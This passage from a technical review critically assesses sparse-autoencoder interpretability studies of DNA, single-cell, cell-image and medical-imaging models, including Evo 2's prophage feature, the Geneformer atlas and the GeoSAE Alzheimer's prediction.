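Ranking features by the size of the difference can be misleading. Suppose one feature averages 0.5 on viral DNA and 0 elsewhere, while another averages 3.0 on viral DNA and 2.4 elsewhere. The search ranks the second higher because its difference is 0.6, although the first separates the two groups better. Goodfire also scored many features with the domain-level F1 that Simon and Zou introduced, which helps catch such cases.

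The search starts from labels, so it cannot by itself find a concept that nobody has named. It can lead to a discovery only afterwards, if the chosen feature activates on sequence that the annotation does not cover.

### The prophage feature

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Some insert their DNA into the bacterium's chromosome, where it is called a prophage. Bacteria also keep short pieces of earlier invaders' DNA, called spacers, in a part of the genome known as a CRISPR array. Identical repeats separate the spacers.

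To find a prophage feature, Brixi and colleagues took 100 randomly chosen genomes and compared feature activation in regions that the program geNomad had marked as phage DNA with activation in the bacterial DNA on either side. Feature f/19746 showed the largest difference. They then looked at where else it fires.

| Where f/19746 fires | What this supports | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated prophages in *E. coli*, including the degraded prophage CPZ-55 | The feature tracks prophages in a well-studied genome | Rediscovery |
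| Spacers in a CRISPR array | The feature also covers short pieces of phage DNA, or something about the array | Rediscovery, since biologists already knew where spacers come from |
| Scrambled spacers, and the DNA after the last repeat | In the array, the feature does not need a real phage sequence | A result about the model, not about nature |
| Regions that geNomad had not marked, with genes often found in prophages | These may be missed prophages or other mobile DNA | Candidate finding |

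The plot of the *E. coli* genome is somewhat cleaner than the raw data, because the team set a feature's weight on a base to zero if the feature was inactive on both neighbouring bases.

The most informative experiment scrambled the CRISPR spacers. The feature still fired even though scrambling destroys the order of the bases, so a memorised phage sequence cannot explain the result. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates CRISPR spacers with phage sequences. But the feature might instead mark any stretch that fits poorly with the surrounding genome. That would include prophages, and also spacers, scrambled or not, because what follows a CRISPR repeat is hard to predict. Inserting scrambled DNA of the same length between two ordinary genes would test this. If the feature fired there too, "prophage" would be the wrong label.

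The unmarked regions contain genes for integrases, which insert DNA into a chromosome, and invertases, which flip a piece of it. Other mobile elements also carry integrases, so these genes are better evidence for "mobile DNA" than for "prophage". Brixi and colleagues showed only the three unmarked regions where the feature was strongest, so it is unclear how many of the others have similar support.

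### An independent test on 80 genomes

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes in which experts had marked the locations of 386 prophages. It scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. This measure suits the task because prophages make up a small part of most genomes.

| Method | Score |
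|---|---|
| geNomad | 0.794 |
| Neural network on Evo 2's plain activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller DNA model trained on bacteria and viruses | 0.658 |
| Evo 2 feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

The feature did not improve on the plain activations, but it came fairly close considering that the neural network had learned from thousands of labelled fragments and could use all 4,096 numbers in each activation. People who only want to find prophages are better off with geNomad, which uses a neural network and also compares sequences with known viral genes.

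The average also hides large differences between genomes. In some, the feature fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it fired weakly everywhere or on unrelated DNA. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have learned too little about some groups of bacteria, or may spread the prophage signal over several parts of the network. If the signal is spread out, a regression on several features should detect prophages better than f/19746 alone.

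They also checked the genes in 305 regions that at least two of their classifiers had flagged as phage DNA but the experts had not annotated. They judged 22 to be likely prophages, 92 to be possible prophages, and the other 191 to be weak signals, other mobile elements or unlikely prophages. The best examples had many genes for the phage's head and tail, which are much stronger evidence than an integrase. Classifiers found these regions, not f/19746, but the low share of likely prophages is a reason not to assume that Brixi and colleagues' three regions are prophages.

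*LAMBDA* compares Evo 2 with a control copy that has random weights. A linear probe on Evo 2's activations separated 8,000-base phage fragments from bacterial ones with a score of 0.974, and the same probe on the control scored 0.704. Training clearly improved the score, but the untrained copy also did well above chance, so feature f/19746 needs the same control.

### Frameshifts, exons and the woolly mammoth

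Cells translate a gene three bases at a time. Deleting one base shifts every later group of three, and this frameshift usually ruins the protein. Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into thousands of human coding sequences and ran the contrastive search on a second dictionary, trained only on eukaryotic DNA. They found a feature, f/24278, that activates just after frameshifts and on mutations that end the protein too early. It activates less on milder mutations.

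The Evo 2 team suggests that features like f/24278 can indicate how severe a mutation is. This feature seems to detect a broken reading frame, which is only part of severity, since a frameshift near the end of a gene may do little harm. Evo 2's ordinary output is also informative, because the probability it gives to a sequence falls much further after a frameshift than after a mutation that leaves the protein unchanged. A fair test would measure whether f/24278 adds any information beyond that probability. To classify mutations in the breast cancer gene *BRCA1*, the team trained a neural network on the larger Evo 2 model's plain activations, and the network reached an AUROC of 0.95.

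Most human genes consist of exons, which the cell keeps in the final message, and introns, which it cuts out. Four features cover this structure:

- f/15680 fires on coding sequence
- f/28339 fires on introns
- f/1050 fires on the first bases of an exon that follows an intron
- f/25666 fires on the last base of an exon before an intron

Brixi and colleagues applied these features to the woolly mammoth genome, and the features marked out its exons and introns. Evo 2 could not have memorised this genome, because it was not in the training data. But mammoth genes resemble those of other mammals, so this is a fairly small generalisation from the human genome. The coding feature also fires on bacterial genes, which is more impressive. The team had also trained a small network on plain activations to recognise exons in species it had not seen. Comparing this network with the features on the mammoth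 genome would show which is better for annotation.

The evidence for all these features is where they fire. The preprint's abstract claims that Evo 2 "autonomously learns" biological features, while *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the *Nature* version, makes the weaker claim that it learns representations "associated with" them. The *Nature* version adds laboratory experiments, but these do not concern the dictionary. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*, collaborators put designed DNA into mouse stem cells and found that it was open or tightly packed largely where predicted. Evo 2 generated that DNA with guidance from two other prediction models, not from SAE features.

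### Fifty-five concepts

A few well-chosen features cannot show how good a dictionary is overall. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared SAE features with Evo 2's plain activations on 55 annotations of human DNA. The SAE features were more interpretable for 42 of the annotations. For 26 of those 42, just under half of the full set, they also matched the annotation well, with an F1 above 0.7.

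On the other 13, the features were no better than the plain activations. A single neuron may already track the concept, leaving nothing for the SAE to add. The SAE may have split the concept over several features or missed it altogether. Or the layer may hold little information about the concept, in which case both would score badly. A probe on the full activation would help distinguish these cases. If the probe does well where the best feature and the best neuron both do badly, the layer holds the information but the SAE has failed to isolate it.

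Even the 42 wins were in how closely features matched concepts, not in performance on a practical task. The study also found that training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved recovery of human concepts. Features from intermediate layers did best, so layer 26 may not be the best choice for every question.

### Transcription factors and regulatory DNA

Brixi and colleagues report features that fire on patterns in human promoters, the regions where the cell starts copying a gene. These patterns closely resemble known binding sites of transcription factors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang looked for such features in HyenaDNA, a much smaller model trained on the human genome. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the model's third layer and compared the features with binding sites on chromosome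 14 from the JASPAR database.

Some features matched the binding sites of particular transcription factors, and others matched single bases, such as cytosine. The single-base features reveal little about what HyenaDNA has learned, as with a "proline" feature in a protein model. The binding-site features are more interesting, but JASPAR's sites are places where the DNA matches a known pattern, and proteins bind at only some of them. The study did not compare the features with plain activations or with an untrained model, so it does not show that the SAE improved anything.

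*Hidden State Genomics* trained SAEs on all 24 layers of Nucleotide Transformer v2. Matches between features and maps of regulatory DNA were inconsistent from layer to layer, and the paper concludes that they are insufficient for causal claims. Editing features linked to DNA that binds the cancer drug cisplatin sometimes eliminated a classifier's ability to predict binding and sometimes shifted its predictions gradually. The paper also concludes that Nucleotide Transformer represents local sequence patterns better than the wider logic of gene regulation.

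Nagai and colleagues argue that this is to be expected because many different sequences can regulate a gene in the same way, so evolution preserves the exact sequence less strictly than it does in proteins. Training a model only to predict bases therefore does little to make it represent regulation. They recommend adding, removing and moving a pattern in the input DNA to test whether a feature corresponds to a regulatory mechanism. *Genome-Factory* (2025), which presents a software library with a built-in SAE, likewise describes that module as an initial step and not a fully validated tool for discovery.

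### Filtering structural variant calls

Programs that search for structural variants in sequencing data also report some that are not there. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* tested whether SAE features from Evo 2 could help remove these false calls. Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck used 50,795 calls, 88% of them real, from two people's genomes.

| Filter | F1 |
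|---|---|
| Random forest on 15 simple measurements | 95.7% |
| No further filter | 93.8% |
| Neural network on SAE features | 92.4% |
| Rejecting calls that activate features linked to errors | 91.1% |

Both filters based on SAE features scored lower than no filter. The most likely reason is that Evo 2 received only the reference genome around each call. The best single clue to a real variant was the number of sequencing reads that supported it, which was available to the random forest but is not in the reference genome. The study reports no score for Evo 2's plain activations, so the poor result may have little to do with the SAE.

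Some features responded to recognisable groups of variants. One activated mostly on deletions of Alu elements, sequences of about 300 bases that occur in over a million copies in the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped a known Alu element. Another feature activated almost only on variants on the X chromosome, and a third only on insertions. The insertion feature may partly reflect how the team prepared the data, since an insertion has one position in the reference genome and a deletion has two ends.

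### Steering and contaminated databases

DNA models don't take instructions in words, so amplifying features could be a useful way to control them. Goodfire reported early signs of success with Evo 2 but found steering it considerably harder than steering a language model. *Decode-gLM* used an antibiotic-resistance feature to steer Nucleotide Transformer towards A1408G, a mutation that makes bacteria resistant to a class of antibiotics. The mutation was already known, but the result shows that editing the feature changes the model's predictions in a sensible direction.

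The same study matched features to more than 100 kinds of annotation and used a randomly initialised model to confirm that the features came from training. One feature fired on an enhancer, a sequence that increases gene activity, from the human virus CMV, even though the model's developers had excluded viral genomes from its training data. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases. Laboratories often build this enhancer into engineered DNA, which is one way it could have entered sequences labelled as another organism's. The finding is about the data rather than biology, and other researchers can check it without an experiment by searching the databases for the enhancer's sequence.

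## Uses on single-cell and microscopy models

Almost every cell in the body has the same genome, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different parts of it. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, and single-cell sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in each cell. Developers train single-cell models on counts from tens of millions of cells. Geneformer takes a cell's genes ranked by activity as input, while scGPT takes the genes with their measured values. Both compute an activation for each gene in the cell.

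Biologists hope these models have learned gene regulation, meaning which transcription factors turn which genes on or off. A model that represented this could help predict what happens when a drug blocks a factor. But the training data show only which genes are active together. If the activity of genes A and B rises and falls together, A may control B, B may control A, or a third gene may control both. A model can fill in missing values from this co-expression without representing which gene is the cause.

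### The atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a separate TopK SAE on every layer of both models. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and kept 32 of them active per gene. To name a feature, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes on which it was strongest overlapped more than expected with gene sets from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulation.

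| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers per activation | 1,152 | 512 |
| Cells used for the dictionaries | 2,000 from K562, a leukaemia cell line | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |
| Working features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average variance explained | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Features with a database match | 52.4% | 31.0% |

The matched features correspond to known biology. One in Geneformer's first layer, for example, is strongest on *MKI67*, *TOP2A* and other cell-division genes. The atlas does not include the same matching for neurons or for a random dictionary, so it is unclear how much the SAE contributed. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, a smaller study of another model, AIDO.Cell, partly addresses this question. About 64% of SAE features in that study had a significant match, compared with about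 34% for the raw activations.

Kendiukhov trained a separate dictionary for each layer of Geneformer and chose before training to have about 4 features for each of the layer's 1,152 dimensions. Kendiukhov's estimate that Geneformer compresses its concepts more than 70-fold is too high because Kendiukhov divides the 82,525 features from all layers by the dimensions of only one.

The atlas also compares the features at each layer with the top 50 directions from singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of principal component analysis. Kendiukhov counted a feature as matching if its cosine similarity with one of these directions was above 0.7. Only 189 Geneformer features (0.2%) matched. Kendiukhov calls the other 99.8% "invisible to SVD" and treats this as confirmation of massive superposition.

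The comparison cannot support that conclusion. There are 900 SVD directions, 50 at each of 18 layers, so even if each matched a different feature, only about 1% of features would have a match. A random direction in 1,152 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with a given SVD direction, so nearly all of a random dictionary would be "invisible" too. A feature that matches no single SVD direction may also be a simple mixture of several. The dictionaries explained 77% to 85% of the variance, compared with 31% to 38% for the 50 SVD directions, but an SAE can use a different 32 of its 4,608 directions for every gene.

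Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer. The output changed more at genes in the feature's pathway than at other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the pathway was chosen from the genes on which the feature is strongest, and removing the feature changes the activation most at those genes. In scGPT the median factor was 0.98, so ablation affected pathway genes no more than other genes. The test was unfair to scGPT because the measured gene values had not been saved, so Kendiukhov gave every gene the value 1.

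### What happened when researchers silenced genes

A published dataset records gene activity in K562 cells after researchers used CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) to silence many genes, one at a time. Kendiukhov selected 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors whose known targets appear in the TRRUST database. For each gene, Kendiukhov ran 20 cells in which it was silenced through Geneformer and looked for layer 11 features whose weights differed from those in untreated cells. A transcription factor passed if its known targets were overrepresented among the top genes of those features.

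Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) passed, far below the study's 30% criterion for success. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect two or three to pass.

This negative result is informative because the database matches cannot distinguish regulation from co-expression. A cell division feature matches a pathway whether the model has learned which genes drive division or only that these genes are active together. Silencing a gene can distinguish the two, because the genes it controls should respond, while genes that are only co-expressed with it need not. If a feature's genes are used to choose drug targets, many of them are therefore likely to be co-expressed with the transcription factor rather than controlled by it. The result does not belong on the fourth level of discovery because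 it is about Geneformer, not the cells.

### Is the model or the dictionary at fault?

Kendiukhov blames the model for these results. To test whether the problem was that leukaemia cells use too few transcription factors, Kendiukhov trained new dictionaries with half of the activations from immune, kidney and lung cells. Five factors now passed at layer 11, but none of the original three did, which suggests that many of the passes were luck. The experiment shows only that more varied training cells did not help much, because the new dictionaries had the same size and sparsity as the old ones. At layer 11, the original dictionary left 18% of the variance unexplained, and that part could contain information about regulation.

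A dictionary can miss variables that underlie the data. Schuster (2024, *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*) trained SAEs on simulated data with known underlying variables and reports limits on how well the SAEs recovered them.

The test may also have been too weak. Single-cell counts are noisy, 20 cells per gene is a small sample, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets. Kendiukhov does not report whether the raw gene counts from the same cells would have passed. If they would have failed, it is unreasonable to expect the features to pass. As with Evo 2, a probe trained on the full activations and tested on transcription factors held out of its training set would help to show whether the dictionary is at fault.

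Some evidence against Geneformer comes from tests that don't use a dictionary. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's attention weights with the plain correlation between genes as predictors of what a perturbation affects. For silenced genes in K562 cells, the AUROC was 0.704 for attention and 0.703 for correlation. For activated genes, it was 0.55 for attention and 0.65 for correlation. Attention did better than correlation in RPE1, a line of retinal cells, so Geneformer may hold more information about regulation in some cell types than in others. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) also cites a study in which single-cell foundation models did not outperform simpler baselines at predicting perturbation effects.

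*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a follow-up that ablated features in both models, included another check against CRISPRi data. Its predictions had the right direction 56.4% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Together, these results make the model the more likely source of the problem, at least for K562 cells, but the atlas alone does not establish this.

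### Swapping genes to name a feature

The atlas names each feature after the genes on which it activates most strongly. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) instead tested which genes a feature depends on. They trained SAEs on one summary activation per cell from scGPT and from scVI, a smaller model that describes each cell with 50 numbers.

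For each feature, they took a cell in which it was strong and the most similar cell in which it was inactive. They replaced one gene's value in the first cell with its value in the second and scored the gene by how far the feature's weight fell, so a fall from 6 to 2 gave a score of 4. They averaged each gene's scores over ten strong cells, with three similar cells for each. The highest-scoring genes influenced the features more than did the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups of cells.

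Like other attribution methods for single-cell models, this method explains the model rather than the cell. If a biologist changed a transcription factor's activity in a living cell, the expression of the genes it controls would also change, but in the altered input their values stay the same.

In a comparison missing from the atlas, Claye and colleagues also had an immunologist judge 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The immunologist found the features more interpretable in both models. This is better evidence than a count of database matches, although it depends on one expert and a small sample. The names included "plasmacytoid dendritic cells" and "secretion of chemokines", which are again rediscoveries of known biology.

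Nearly half of the features could not be interpreted by either the immunologist or an automated pathway search, and none of these is a candidate finding yet. Gaps in the databases may explain some of them, since 5,113 of the 8,000 genes in scVI's input have no biological process assigned in the Gene Ontology. Others may have nothing to do with biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports technical as well as biological signals among the features of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer.

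The features did not improve predictions. Logistic regression identified seven cell types with an accuracy of 0.86 using scGPT's features and 0.87 using its neurons. For the three phases of cell division, the accuracies were 0.49 with features and 0.48 with neurons, where guessing would give 0.33. These low scores are not surprising, because scGPT's input included only 8 of the 97 genes commonly used to recognise the phases.

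When Claye and colleagues trained new SAEs on a second collection of immune cells, some features reappeared. The match was closer for scVI than for scGPT, perhaps because scGPT's inputs for the two collections shared only 250 genes. Some matched features had the same interpretation even though their most important genes differed.

### Microscope images that nobody can caption

*CytoSAE* (2025) describes an SAE for DinoBloom-B, a model of blood and bone marrow images, and links the SAE's features to subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia. Haematologists have long used cell shape to diagnose leukaemia, so they can check these features against what they already know.

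Naming is harder in drug discovery, where researchers disable a gene and photograph the cells to see what changes. The change may be too subtle for an expert to describe. Models can measure how similar two changes are, but a similarity score doesn't show what they have in common. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) looked for features that could show this. The models it studied were trained to reconstruct hidden patches in images of stained cells, without any text or labels.

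They replaced the SAE's encoder with a search, in a method they call Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL):

1. Calculate the dot product of the activation with every direction, and select the five highest.
2. Solve for the five weights that together best reconstruct the activation.
3. Subtract this reconstruction, and repeat the search on what is left.

After 20 rounds, at most 100 of the 8,192 features are active. Training then adjusts the directions to reduce the remaining error. Every 100 training steps, the program also finds pairs of directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and replaces one direction in each pair with a random one.

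The subtraction helps when directions overlap. In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the learned encoder gave (0.6, 0.8) a false score of 1.6 on the activation (0, 2). A search that selects one direction per round would first choose (0, 1), because its dot product with the activation is the highest, at 2. Subtracting 2 × (0, 1) leaves (0, 0), so (0.6, 0.8) gets no weight.

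### Whitening with untreated cells

Training minimises squared error, so a dictionary mostly learns the largest differences between images. Many of these are unrelated to the disabled gene. Untreated cells also differ from each other, for example because some are about to divide.

Donhauser and colleagues reduced this variation by whitening the activations with images of untreated cells. They subtracted the average untreated activation, found the principal components of the untreated activations, and divided each component by its standard deviation in those cells. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for one component and 0.5 for another, and disabling a gene shifts the cells by 5 along the first and by 2 along the second. Before whitening, missing these shifts adds 25 and 4 to the dictionary's squared error. After whitening, the shifts are 0.5 and 4, and missing them adds 0.25 and 16, so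 learning the second now reduces the error far more than learning the first.

Whitening based on all the images would also shrink the differences that the disabled genes cause. Whitening based on the controls avoids this and only requires knowing which cells were untreated. Some unwanted variation remains, as the batch row in the next table shows.

### How much biology did the features recover?

The team tested five kinds of label. The accuracies below are for linear probes on the larger model's original activations, averaged so that every class counts equally. A feature's selectivity for a label is the share of images with that label on which the feature is active, minus the share of all other images on which it is active. For example, a feature that is active on 30% of the images for one disabled gene and 5% of the rest has a selectivity of 0.25.

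| Label | Classes | Probe accuracy | Features with selectivity above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 141 |
| Gene disabled with CRISPR, strong effects only | 5 | 94.6% | 2 |
| Functional group of the disabled gene | 39 | 32.1% | 37 |

When the team trained the probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead, accuracy barely changed for cell types, batches and the five strong CRISPR effects. It fell for the siRNA genes and the functional groups, which involve subtler changes. Donhauser and colleagues are unsure whether the cause is the dictionary, the model's size or the way the model represents subtle changes. But the drop in accuracy from the original activations to the reconstructions must come from the dictionary, which lost information about the subtle effects, the ones biologists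 most need help describing. The Geneformer atlas needs the same comparison between original activations and reconstructions.

Whitening mattered more than the choice of algorithm for keeping this information. With whitening, probes did about equally well on reconstructions from ICFL and from a TopK SAE, and without it they did clearly worse. ICFL reconstructed the activations more closely than the TopK SAE, and its features were more selective. But the TopK SAE was a weak baseline, because 8,026 of its 8,192 features were dead after whitening, compared with 341 for ICFL. A TopK SAE trained with a remedy for dead features might have done better.

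The team also compared ICFL with CellProfiler, a program that calculates 964 measurements designed by experts. For images of cells with silenced genes, the best ICFL features were almost as selective as the best CellProfiler measurements, and the two tended to do well on the same genes (*r* = 0.71). This is a strong result for features learned without labels, but it is still a rediscovery of changes that experts could already measure. For a new discovery, a feature would have to mark a change that CellProfiler does not measure, and biologists would have to find the same change in new experiments.

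The most detailed example is a feature linked to disabled genes for adherens junctions, the structures that hold neighbouring cells together. The images that activate it most strongly show small, bright, isolated cells, as a biologist would expect. CRISPR, which was used to disable the genes, does not affect every cell, and a heatmap of the feature separated affected cells from unaffected ones. In five images with 124 cells, an expert judged that 31 looked untreated. The heatmap was dark on 27 of these and bright on all 93 others. The team chose the five images from the eight that matched the feature best, so the separation may be less clear in other images.

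The feature's meaning is also less certain than its link to these genes suggests. The heatmap was about as bright on the empty background as on the affected cells, so the feature may partly detect gaps between cells. Disabling other genes, including *PLK1*, which cells need to divide, produced similar heatmaps. Photographing untreated cells grown far apart would help settle this. If the feature is active in those images too, "sparsely spread cells" would be a better name than "adherens junctions".

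## Uses on medical images and clinical language models

Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases from thin, stained slices of tissue. Le, Shen and colleagues trained a dictionary of 3,072 features on PLUTO, a model of tissue images, in one of the first medical uses of SAEs (*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Some features responded to cells and tissue, such as red blood cells, mucin or poorly differentiated cancer, and others to surgical ink, folds or blur. The clearest feature tracked plasma cells, a type of immune cell. Its weight had a correlation of 0.70 with the number of plasma cells in an image, compared with 0.29 for the best single neuron.

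These correlations come from breast, lung and prostate slides outside the SAE's training data. They were lower for other cells, from 0.63 for lymphocytes down to 0.21 for fibroblasts. Le and colleagues report that the biological features also appeared in a separate collection of skin, head and neck cancers. The cell counts came from another machine-learning model, not pathologists, so a feature could score well by reproducing that model's mistakes. Nearly half of the features were specific to one staining method, which means much of the dictionary depended on how the laboratory prepared the slide.

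### What ten features keep from a CT or MRI scan

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 two-dimensional slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries on BiomedParse, a model specialised for medical images, and DINOv3, a general image model. For each model they tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, and kept all the scans from three institutions for testing. The AUROCs below are for classifying anatomy.

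| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 |
| AUROC with the original activations | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Share of that AUROC kept by the best dictionary | 90.2% | 93.0% |
| Share kept with only ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% |

The last two rows overstate how much performance is kept, because random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and would score 55% on the same measure. With ten features, BiomedParse's AUROC falls from 0.907 to about 0.80. Counting only AUROC above 0.5, ten features keep about 73% of the performance for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

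Wesp and colleagues also ran the untrained-model test, which few medical studies do. Dictionaries trained on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights explained up to 0.915 of the variance, but their features reached an AUROC of at most 0.651. So the usefulness of the original features comes from what BiomedParse learned.

A doctor could use features to find similar scans. Wesp and colleagues kept the five strongest features of each image, searched for images with similar values, and measured how similar the results were in the original activations. For BiomedParse, the average cosine similarity was 0.954, compared with 0.976 for a search with the full activation. But a single feature gave 0.93, so BiomedParse's activations may be alike for most scans. The study does not report the similarity of randomly chosen images, which would show whether this is true. For DINOv3, five features gave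 0.831 and the full activation gave 0.895.

In one trial search, the team used a text query for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient. BiomedParse's dictionary had no feature for abdominal CT alone, and the search returned chest images. The search with DINOv3's dictionary returned the right part of the body but did not capture the patient's age. A more serious limitation for medicine is that the scans show normal anatomy, so the study cannot show whether a small tumour, which changes little of an image, would still be represented after the image is reduced to ten features.

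MedGemma, Google's medical model for text and images, named the 100 features with the highest coherence scores in each dictionary. In a separate run, it picked the right name from five options for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. No radiologist checked the names.

### Chest X-rays

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained 8,192 features on the last layer of MedCLIP, the chest X-ray model that Pedersen and colleagues had probed for signs of a drain shortcut. Renzulli's team used MedGemma to name each feature and then to predict from the name whether an X-ray activates the feature, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They found 21 features with distinct names and an accuracy above 70%, but only two neurons that met both criteria.

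This comparison favours the dictionary because it has far more units. It has roughly 5,700 features, excluding the 30% or so that were dead, while MedCLIP's last layer has 512 neurons. If the team tested all of them, the 21 features and two neurons that passed are each about 0.4% of their group. The team removed duplicate names before counting, and the full distribution of scores still favours the features, so they may be somewhat easier to name than neurons, although very few of them passed.

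The names also show how hard it is to separate a disease from its treatment. One feature's name combines a severe right-sided pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place". Either the dictionary has merged the disease and its treatment into one feature, or MedGemma has described everything visible in the top images. A radiologist could find out which by checking the feature's weight on pneumothorax X-rays without tubes.

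In 2024, Abdulaal and colleagues composed radiology reports from feature descriptions. Renzulli and colleagues describe the diagnostic performance of these reports as competitive. Wesp and colleagues point out that the method named the features using existing text, which their own CT and MRI scans lacked. A doctor can trace a statement in a generated report to a feature and look at other X-rays that activate it. But if a feature has the wrong name, the same error will appear in every report that uses it.

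### Brain scans and the effect of age

Healthy brains shrink with age, and Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people. A feature that detects ordinary ageing will therefore correlate with Alzheimer's too. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, corrected for this when they labelled the features of BrainIAC, a model of brain MRI scans. Let *x* be the correlation between a feature and the diagnosis, *y* the correlation between the feature and age, and *z* the correlation between the diagnosis and age. The correlation that remains after adjusting for age is

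*(x − yz) / √((1 − y²)(1 − z²))*

If *x* = 0.4, *y* = 0.6 and *z* = 0.5, the result is 0.1/0.69, or about 0.14, so age explains most of the apparent link with Alzheimer's in this example. Nerrise and colleagues gave each feature the label with the strongest significant correlation after this adjustment. The possible labels were diagnosis, sex, the risk gene *APOE4* and five other conditions, such as diabetes. Without the adjustment, no feature would have received an Alzheimer's label, because every feature correlated more strongly with age than with the diagnosis.

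The team also found that most features in an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 9 were dead, with only 23 of 1,536 working. They added a penalty that pushes scans with similar activations towards similar scores before the sparsity rule applies. This penalty also gives dead features a gradient, and it raised the number of working features to 161.

The main test was to predict which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment would go on to develop Alzheimer's disease.

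| Input to the regression | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 16 most active GeoSAE features | 0.746 |
| 16 features of an ordinary TopK SAE | 0.737 |
| 16 principal components | 0.734 |
| All 768 numbers in the activation | 0.687 |
| Age, sex and *APOE4* | 0.643 |
| 13 GeoSAE features labelled with other conditions | 0.507 |

The features scored only 0.012 higher than principal components, and the team had compared layers and settings on the same people. The score for the full activation is uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives it as 0.732. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the GeoSAE regression identified 49% of the people who later developed Alzheimer's, which is too few to rely on in a clinic.

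The chance-level score in the last row is evidence that features for other illnesses do not drive the prediction. The labels show less clearly what does. Only five of the 16 features have an Alzheimer's label, while six have a sex label and five an *APOE4* label. Each feature gets only one label, so a "sex" feature may also carry information about the disease.

When Nerrise and colleagues applied the dictionary to 1,266 Australian scans, the features' age-adjusted correlations with the diagnosis closely matched those in the original data (*r* = 0.89). Two of the most predictive features relate to the hippocampus and its surroundings, where Alzheimer's is known to begin, so the result is a rediscovery of known biology that holds on independent data. Predicting who will progress from mild impairment to Alzheimer's remains untested on the Australian data, because only 11 people in that group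 did.

Adjusting for age does not remove other confounders. At each layer, between 11 and 29 features were associated with the scanner's manufacturer. At layer 9, 26 features were associated with memantine, an Alzheimer's drug. Nerrise and colleagues link the medication features to such drugs' effects on the brain, but a simpler explanation is that doctors prescribe memantine to patients whose disease is more advanced.

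### Disease, scanner or patient group?

The cleanest way to find scanner features is to scan the same tissue on two scanners. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used paired images of 8,141 prostate cancer samples from two scanners. They trained a linear classifier on 3,840 SAE features to tell the scanners apart, then zeroed the features that most strongly indicated the second scanner. They then trained another classifier on images from the first scanner only to predict whether the cancer would return within five years of surgery. The last column of the table averages four further sets of images, for which the laboratory had changed how it prepared or scanned the samples.

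| Input to the relapse classifier | AUROC, two known scanners | AUROC, four new sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| Features without the top 256 for the scanner | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| Features without the top 3,500 for the scanner | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Removing scanner features helped a little, but the best result on new images required removing 91% of the dictionary. It is unlikely that all 3,500 removed features mainly detect the scanner. The classifier may generalise better simply because, with only 340 inputs left, it is less likely to fit noise. Removing 3,500 random features instead would test this. Witte and colleagues made that comparison for image clustering, but report none for relapse prediction. On one of the four new image sets, the original activations still did best.

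It makes sense to remove a feature that tracks the scanner, since a scanner cannot cause a cancer to return, but age and sex can affect a patient's risk. A feature that tracks age may improve a prediction of Alzheimer's, but it adds no information to the patient's record. For such features, it seems better to test whether they improve a prediction that already uses age, sex and known risk factors. Nerrise and colleagues compared their features with these factors but did not report a regression on both together. A hospital should also compare error rates for each patient group before and after removing a feature, because the overall AUROC can rise while predictions for one group get worse.

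### Why MedGemma changes its answer

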